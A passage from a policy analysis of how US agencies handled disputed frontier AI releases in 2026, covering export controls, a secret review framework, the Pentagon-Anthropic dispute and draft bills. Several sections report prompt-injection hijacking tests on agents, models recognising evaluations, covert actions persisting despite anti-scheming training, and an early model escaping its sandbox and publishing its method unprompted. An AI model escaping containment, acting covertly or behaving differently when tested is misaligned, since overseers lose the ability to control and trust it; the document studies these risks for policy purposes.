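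Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that, by its own figures, stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter gave these commitments as the basis for lifting the controls, and that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

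These promises work much like the conditions in a foreign investment case, but fewer of their details are public. Anthropic's list has no end date and names nobody to check compliance. The company also has no protection like CFIUS's safe harbor, because a change in circumstances would be enough to bring the ban back.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the system does not require approval. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the result but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He also noted that the same bureau was letting advanced chips go to China in return for a share of the revenue.

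According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own civilian testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the ban. CAISI had been told to stop publishing, so the public learned of its view only from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

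Anthropic's customers send requests to the model over the internet without receiving a copy of it. The model weights stay on servers that the company controls or rents. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. The question is whether a customer who sees only the model's answers has received controlled technology.

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted it for several reasons. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the position that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets neither the source code nor the underlying technology. The opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. (This second argument is weaker, because Congress sometimes passes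 laws to confirm a power that an agency claims.)

The lawyers also questioned whether an AI model is "technology". Under the export rules, that word covers information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify such an item in his letter. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights but not the models themselves.

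The ban's scope was also a problem. BIS's power over military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner, including a Canadian nurse using Fable 5 to draft a letter.

The government's strongest argument was the danger the models posed. Mayer Brown accepted that their reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services. The 2018 act also lets Commerce move quickly on emerging technologies, though an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

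Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Once Commerce lifted the controls, it could argue that the court had nothing left to decide, much as the Air Force could after withdrawing patent secrecy orders. An agency can therefore use a doubtful power for a few weeks at little legal risk if the company would rather negotiate than sue.

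### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI said that it had shown the model to the government beforehand, that officials had requested the limited launch, and that it had told them who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

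This was a staged release, which officials had been unable to organise for the bird flu papers. OpenAI could arrange one in days because it controls every user's access and can widen that access at any time.

Officials are not known to have used any legal power. OpenAI agreed to a request, and described the arrangement as a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable process. But the request came within two weeks of Commerce shutting down a competitor's model. PYMNTS reported that the administration had pressured the company. It also quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, who told Politico that the approval system was opaque and "almost vibes-based".

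Critics from different political camps concluded that the government now licensed frontier models in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the system voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more industry-friendly Foundation for American Innovation, made the same argument the day GPT-5.6 launched. The evidence from June supports them. One company launched without satisfying officials and lost its model for 18 days, and the next company waited for permission. But two cases in one month don't prove that a lasting system exists, and the administration was due to replace these improvised arrangements by 1 August.

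### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration met its deadline. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official didn't describe its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

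The White House did not plan to publish any of Trump's AI framework, and most of what is known about it comes from Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Companies may submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once developers have released them.

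Leaving released models alone reflects the fact that nobody can recall their weights. But it leaves American developers without guidance for the week before a release, when an objection could still work. Some experts also told Axios that the approach could help Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models and have no reason to seek the American government's favour.

By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the AI review framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan reported that officials had largely excluded open-source developers from previews of the framework. Large companies that know the rules have an advantage over small ones that don't. Several senators also wrote to the administration for information. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many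 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the procedure. A published benchmark might tell an attacker which abilities to look for, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it. But publishing the name of the official who decides, the deadline and the route of appeal would not help a foreign intelligence service. The government publishes all three for exports of missile parts and jet engine technology, some of which are at least as sensitive.

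### The accord, the Super Intelligence Force and CAISI's new name

On 29 September the administration turned to a one-page voluntary accord, which Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (now the owner of xAI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee all three. Trump called this "self-policing". The accord has no legal force, and says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

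The companies choose and pay their auditors. Unlike a CFIUS agreement, the accord doesn't let the government reject an auditor or fine a company. It also doesn't give security agencies a way to object to a launch.

On the same day, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

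On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Crowell & Moring. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are also members. The force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. None of the named leaders comes from Commerce, although Commerce imposed the only ban of the year and employs the testers.

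By November officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press. The unit still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. It still wasn't publishing reports, which members of Congress had begun to question in August. Critics feared that political appointees could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it influence and money. Both could be right, but without published reports, outsiders would have trouble telling whether findings had been softened or suppressed. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the unit.

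Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported from Reuters. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each was to have minimum standards for those controls and would aim to hold its board committee's first meeting. These are the first dates for checking whether the companies are keeping to the accord, but the statement included no penalty for missing them.

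Members of Congress have proposed several laws. The FRONTIER Act would address developers' risk management and outside evaluation, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders, according to Tech Policy Press and Crowell & Moring. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add independent audits and security testing.

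### Which of these were disputes between agencies?

Very few of these events fit the pattern in which a civilian regulator wants to allow a release and a security agency objects.

| Episode | Who disagreed | Civilian body against security agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of testing | Officials who favoured CAISI, and the National Cyber Director and his allies | Partly, but they disagreed about who should test models, not about a release |
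| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce and the White House, and Anthropic | Not on the public record; a civilian department imposed the ban |
| GPT-5.6 | Officials who wanted a limited launch, and OpenAI | Unknown; nobody has said which agency made the request |
| The unpublished framework | The White House, and outside groups and senators | No, this was about secrecy |
| The September accord | Nobody who signed it | No |
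| Military use of Claude | The Pentagon and Anthropic | No, this was a customer's quarrel with a supplier |

The contest over CAISI comes closest to a dispute between a civilian regulator and a national security agency, but the known opponent was a White House office. The NSA gained more formal power than any other agency in 2026, yet none of the accounts shows it objecting to a particular model.

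The Fable 5 case may still have involved such a dispute. If one part of the government approved the launch and another reversed the decision three days later, officials must have disagreed about the model, or at least about the new evidence. Lutnick wrote that the later talks were meant "to ensure alignment across the US Government", which suggests that more than one agency had to be satisfied. He did not name the agencies or explain what they had disagreed about. An agency that recommends denying an ordinary export licence must record its reasons, but nobody outside the government knows whether officials did so in this case.

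## Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

The spectrum, export and investment procedures all begin with a transaction that someone has the legal power to refuse, but a company launching an AI model in the United States doesn't need anyone's permission. AI differs in other ways too. Some of these differences would make a procedure copied from the older regimes unworkable, while others are smaller than they look because those regimes had similar problems.

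### There is no decision to object to

When the Pentagon opposed Ligado, it knew that the FCC would eventually vote, and the Pentagon could challenge the result. No federal statute gives a civilian regulator equivalent authority over the release of an AI model. A security agency that opposes a release has to persuade the developer or use a power that Congress created for another purpose, as Commerce did when it used export law against Fable 5. According to Mondaq (2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

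The president probably can't fill this gap alone. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that a mandatory licence would need a statute, that Executive Order 14409 invokes none, and that courts would quickly stop a scheme without one. It also points out that the order sets no limit on the partner stage, so the government and the developer might never release a model more widely. In that case nobody would have refused the release, so nobody would have to give reasons or defend them in court.

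Officials delayed the bird flu papers and the full launch of GPT-5.6 just by asking, so objections can work even when there is no government decision to contest. But both delays depended on the owner's cooperation, and the developer most likely to refuse may be the one that worries officials most. The lack of a decision is therefore the most serious of the differences.

Congress could supply part of what is missing. The Congressional Research Service cites a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment. But someone would still need the authority to decide which results should stop a launch.

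### A score depends on how the testers got it

Ligado and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a 1-decibel loss of signal quality counted as harm, but a decibel meant the same thing to both. AI testers have no comparable unit. Their scores depend on the model and on the prompts, tools, safeguards and number of attempts used in the test.

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) by hiding instructions in material the agent would read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. New attacks, developed with British testers, raised the figure to 81% against the same model. An official who had seen only the 11% figure might have thought the agent fairly safe. In another comparison, giving attackers 25 attempts instead of one raised their average success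 rate from 57% to 80%.

The software around a model also affects its test scores. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that changing only this software could move scores on a standard set of programming problems by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

A model's safeguards can completely hide an ability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude instead of the one Anthropic builds for government, and that the model refused some of the agency's prompts. A tester who ran those prompts would have learned about the safeguards but very little about what the underlying model could do.

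Models can also recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

An AI model's awareness that it is being tested can change the test's result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user, reduced the rate of such actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the paper also found that the trained model reasoned more often about being tested, and that this reasoning itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

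If a model can recognise that it is being tested, this is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model can't fake a hacking skill it lacks, although it might fail to show one it has. A working attack is therefore strong evidence of danger, while a failed one may only mean that the testers gave up too early. A developer can never fully prove that its model cannot do something, so who bears the burden of proof may decide the dispute before anyone runs a test.

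Uncertain scores make a dispute harder to judge, but not impossible. Spectrum engineers had a milder version of this problem, because their assumptions about buildings could matter far more than the single decibel in dispute. AI testers can likewise agree in advance on prompts, tools and the number of attempts, but their agreement will go out of date sooner because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

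### The developer knows the model and the agency knows the threat

In the GPS dispute, the FCC had its own engineers and could compare tests from several laboratories. But judging the danger of a frontier model takes knowledge from both the developer and security agencies. The developer has the weights, the records of past use and most of the people who understand the system. The agencies know more about which foreign groups would misuse it and what those groups still can't do.

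On 2 March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence in court that it could not. Once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, the model does not change, and Anthropic can neither shut it down nor see what users type.

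Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March. A week later, in his next declaration, he dropped it and discussed only the risk from future versions. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon tested each version before approving it. Even so, one of the Pentagon's most senior technology officials had apparently misunderstood who controlled the model.

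Exporters and satellite companies also know their products better than officials do, so this difference is one of degree, and giving the government access to models can reduce it. Executive Order 14409 provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property terms when a developer shares a model with the government. But the Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract attackers.

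A security agency could also have explained a classified concern to at least one developer, because Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### Which releases can be undone

A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on servers the developer controls, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Withdrawal can't undo attacks already carried out, however. Once a developer posts a model's weights, other people can keep copies, so the weights can't be recalled any more than a published paper can.

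A developer may also be unable to recall a closed model. The public can't download the Pentagon's copies of Claude, but Anthropic can't switch those copies off. Thieves who stole the weights could also keep using them. An official who accepts a launch because the developer can reverse it should ask where every copy will be.

Open models also limit what a delay can achieve. Holding back a closed model protects people only until someone posts an open one with the same dangerous abilities. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report put the gap at three to six months. The two estimates used different tests, so the size of the gap is as uncertain as the scores.

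A 90-day hold would use up more than a third of the lead on CAISI's estimate, and all of it on the shortest of DeepSeek's estimates. Such a hold may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive cyber security work before releasing a version to the public. If software makers can repair the flaws a model finds before attackers get a similar tool, a delay of a few weeks may prevent a lot of damage. If nobody repairs anything during the hold, it only postpones the danger and keeps a useful tool from people who could have used it to prepare.

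Under the satellite imagery rules, officials consider whether customers can already get similar pictures abroad. For AI, they also need to consider how soon similar capabilities will be available elsewhere. The average gap between open and frontier models is only a rough guide, because open models may be much further behind, or hardly behind at all, in the one ability that worries a security agency.

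### Ninety days and two model launches

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and launched its successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, 63 days later. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6 after another 17 days.

If an agency had objected to the first Mythos under the export licence timetable, and everyone had used all the time allowed, on day 63 the case would have been waiting for the assistant secretaries to vote on the first appeal. The cabinet secretaries would have decided on day 85, by which time the developer had already replaced the model and a competitor had responded with its own.

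The 90-day limit is less damaging than it sounds, because it is a maximum and officials can move faster when they want to. Commerce, for example, imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic within 18 days. Officials can also impose a restriction first and settle the dispute afterwards, as the imagery rules allow in an emergency. Even a late decision can be useful if it settles a question that will come up again, such as how much help with cyberattacks is too much.

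A greater difficulty is that evidence about an AI model soon goes out of date. Officials who approved a machine tool last year can usually assume that the same tool is on sale this year. AI developers can't update a model like ordinary software, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted of Claude. They train a replacement, which someone has to test from the beginning. Safeguards can change even faster, as Fable 5's did during the June dispute. If every new version reopened the same argument, the officials hearing it could become as overloaded as the export licensing committee was after the 2023 chip rules.

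### The objector may also be a customer

Security agencies also had their own interests in the GPS and encryption disputes, but with AI they may want to use the product whose release they are judging. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. News reports cited in the California case said that the NSA, whose director now sets the threshold for covered frontier models, had begun using Mythos in the spring.

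An agency in this position might want a model approved quickly for its own use, or withheld from everyone else. It might also let a contract dispute influence its view of the supplier. No public evidence shows that any agency has done any of this when reviewing a launch, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how closely purchasing and security judgments can be linked.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

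On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first would treat the company as a risk and the second would treat it as essential to national security.

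Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo from Michael dated the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

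The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders need to know that a tool will do what the law allows. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

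Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Its limits on Claude's use were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The California court ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

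| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes, and the government did not show one | No; training a model not to perform certain tasks can be enough |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
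| Did Anthropic have a right to respond before the designation? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The disagreement over motive comes from the difference between the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the California court had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that section 4713 did not require a bad motive. The judges also drew opposite conclusions about speech from much the same events, and the difference between the statutes doesn't explain that.

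Michael's email and the agencies' continuing interest in Mythos make it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. That weakens the Pentagon's position much more in the California case than in the Washington one, where the majority required only that the supplier limited what its product would do. Neither court doubted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike. National Law Review suggested that this reading could even apply to an online software company that can cut off customers for not paying.

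On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former security officials supported Anthropic, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and supplied its reasons later.

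The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court appears not to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. Until it does, the designation under section 4713 stays in force and agencies can keep making contractors remove Anthropic's products from covered work (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026).

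The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use a model it had bought, so it offers little direct evidence about public releases. But it gives developers a reason to be careful about opposing an agency that both buys their models and judges the next one. Anthropic told the California court that if the full set of measures returned, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue. The older regimes allowed objections from agencies with a stake in the outcome but left the final decision to someone else, such as the FCC. That protection is weaker here because no civilian regulator makes the final decision, and the president had ordered every department, including Commerce, to stop using Anthropic's products.

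### Harm before any release

An AI model can do damage while its developer is training or testing it. By contrast, a radio transmitter can't interfere with GPS until someone switches it on, and a machine tool can't help a foreign army while it is still in the factory.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an internal test of an early version of the model. The company put the model in a restricted computing environment and told it to try to escape and message the researcher in charge. The model found a way to reach the wider internet and sent the message. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

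The researchers had asked for the escape, and Anthropic did not report serious damage, so this was closer to a warning than a disaster. But it happened before any outside partner had the model. A security agency that could object only just before a public launch would have had no say in whether the test was safe to run.

Executive Order 14409 applies slightly earlier, because developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development. But asking is voluntary, and the framework described in the order does not cover a company's own use of the model. This gap will matter more if developers come to rely on unreleased models for their own work.

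Pathogen research is the closest precedent, since a dangerous virus can escape from a laboratory long before anyone publishes a paper about it. But the government can review experiments at the funding stage only if it is funding them, and the leading AI companies mostly pay for their own training. Reviewing that training at a similarly early stage would require legislation from Congress or the companies' agreement.

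### What carries over

The older regimes are still a good guide to how officials should raise and answer objections. Export officials who recommend denying a licence must first give reasons and a legal basis. In the Anthropic designation, Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and Michael's memo followed on the Monday. Nothing about AI required the announcement to come before the memo. An emergency can justify a short hold before the evidence is complete, but the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and had given itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

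Companies should also see as much of the case against them as secrecy allows, which is the minimum the court set in *Ralls*. Anthropic received the documents behind the section 3252 designation only after it sued. The claim that it could switch off Claude during an operation did not hold up for long once the company could answer it. If Michael had put the same claim to Anthropic's engineers in February, the Pentagon might have dropped it before basing the designation on it.

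As the Ligado case shows, a condition on release is useful only if someone can carry it out, and this is equally true for AI. A developer can promise to withdraw a model that it hosts, but it cannot keep that promise for copies it has delivered to a customer or posted online.

Officials also still need to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about who should decide. Pentagon and Anthropic engineers could have tested how often Claude picks the wrong target, but not whether a supplier may refuse a lawful use of its product.

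## A procedure for a disputed AI release

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on how officials should settle a dispute over releasing an AI model, although its members had drafted several bills. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It will expire when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, unless it becomes law first. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The details may therefore change, but the bills and their critics already offer answers to most of the questions a procedure has to settle.

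### Whether to review models before release

In May, when the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models, Loesel (2026) opposed any such requirement in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. He argued that officials can demand concessions if a company can't earn money from a model until they clear it. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel pointed to China, where internet platforms had to register their algorithms from 2022 and AI developers had to pass security assessments from 2023. Regulators there gradually began to withhold approval until a model also satisfied them ideologically. He would keep the voluntary testing at CAISI, with developers sharing models that have new abilities a few weeks before launch.

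American courts can restrain a regulator in ways that Chinese courts can't, so the same drift is less likely in the United States. But Loesel's warning is a good reason to define the grounds for a refusal narrowly.

His alternative was already in place in June but did not stop Commerce from using export law against Fable 5. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a government without a proper review process falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. By his account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the ban came within about 24 hours. Rasser describes letting a company's untested claims decide what the public can use as capture. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers, safeguards against capture, enough money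 and, eventually, mutual recognition with allies.

Loesel's supporters could reply that the events of June proved their point, because officials who found a choke point used it. But the officials' conduct is a better argument for limiting the government's power by law than for leaving it undefined.

The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course. Developers could launch without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Officials would have much less leverage over ordinary launches, but they might not learn of a danger until the model is already public.

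### Who decides

A civilian agency can weigh a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and it can usually publish more of its reasoning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. The bill's emergency procedure gives no formal role to the Pentagon or the NSA, which know far more than Commerce about foreign attackers. Commerce's testing unit is also small.

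Congress has considered giving the job to other civilian agencies. An earlier Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed giving the Energy Department the power to approve models before they go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already has supercomputers and national security researchers.

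A security agency would know more about the threat. Under the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would examine the models. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But the NSA has its own uses for hacking tools, and it gains little when the public gets a useful model sooner.

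A joint committee would let each agency see the others' evidence, but it can deadlock, as CFIUS did over Nippon Steel. It would also have its members' weaknesses. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes problems at the three agencies that Executive Order 14409 put in charge of designing the tests: CISA had lost a third of its staff, the NSA had been through a political purge of its leadership, and the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead.

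The White House can settle a dispute between departments faster than anyone else, but it has few technical staff and many people lobby it for favours. The Brennan Center noted that developers could plead their case directly to the president. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress described a hypothetical abuse in which a president, under secret rules, makes his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's.

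| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The NSA, in effect | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Who else takes part | An Under Secretary of Commerce gives advice | Commerce writes the rules with Defense, the NSA and others | The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce give advice |
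| When officials can act | When they find an imminent catastrophic risk, before or after launch | Before a covered model's launch, and again after a substantial change | After events such as a model evading shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths |

The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), is mainly a way to stop a model that is already causing trouble. It would also require developers to build the technical means to shut down or slow their systems.

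The best of these choices is probably a named civilian official who must answer for both the harm a release causes and the benefits a refusal prevents. The NSA and the Pentagon should have a formal right to object, because without one they will take their case to the White House or Congress informally. Rasser and the Brennan Center both want Congress to create a new body. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect that body's leaders from dismissal by the president, so any independence will have to come mainly from deadlines, written reasons and court review.

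### How the European Union and Britain divide the work

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models directly. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch the model.

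Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and formally ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and turn any promises the developer offers into binding commitments. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

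The EU has a civilian decision-maker with real powers but no clear route for a security agency's objection. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes AI systems that are only for military or security purposes. An independent scientific panel can formally alert the Commission to a risk, but a French or German intelligence service can't. It would have to persuade its government either to raise the matter in Brussels or to act under national law. A national ban might then be challenged in court, because the EU's judges have held that invoking national security does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law.

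Britain has neither a licence nor a regulator for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests models before and after launch by agreement with developers. It has no legal power to stop a launch, so developers have less reason to fear it and may share more. But if a developer won't cooperate, a British security agency can only ask ministers to apply pressure. The institute's access to American models may also depend on whether the unpublished White House framework allows it, a question Conner has raised.

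### What triggers a review

Before it finishes training a model, a developer should be able to tell whether officials will review it. The NSA's classified threshold makes that difficult. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review while keeping the detailed tests secret. Export officials did much the same for encryption, publishing the key lengths they controlled but not how they assessed products.

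Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply because the developer knows it in advance. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. De Mooy accepts compute as a first screen but not as a definition of risk, because algorithms become more efficient and developers can add dangerous abilities after the main training run with little extra compute. She would therefore also test for dangerous abilities and consider how the developer plans to release the model. Publishing a model's weights deserves a separate review, even if officials have already cleared the model for use on the developer's servers.

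Some evidence will emerge only after launch, as it did with the Fable 5 bypass. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University told lawmakers that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and wanted them to add a system for reporting harm. The same procedure should handle those reports, but set a higher standard for withdrawing a model that people already depend on.

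### What an objection contains, and who tests it

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order has to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", list the restrictions, suggest a fix if one exists and state what would end the order. A security agency can supply most of this when it objects. A complete objection would contain:

- the outcome the agency wants (refusal, delay or a limit) and the signature of a senior official;
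- the harm it expects, and who would cause it with the model's help;
- the test results, with the prompts, tools, safeguards and number of attempts behind them;
- the results of the same tests on models that the public can already use;
- the conditions that would meet the objection, or the reasons why none would;
- an unclassified summary for the developer.

The comparison with other models is the item an agency is most likely to leave out. Without it, nobody can tell whether a hold would prevent the harm or only move it to another company's model.

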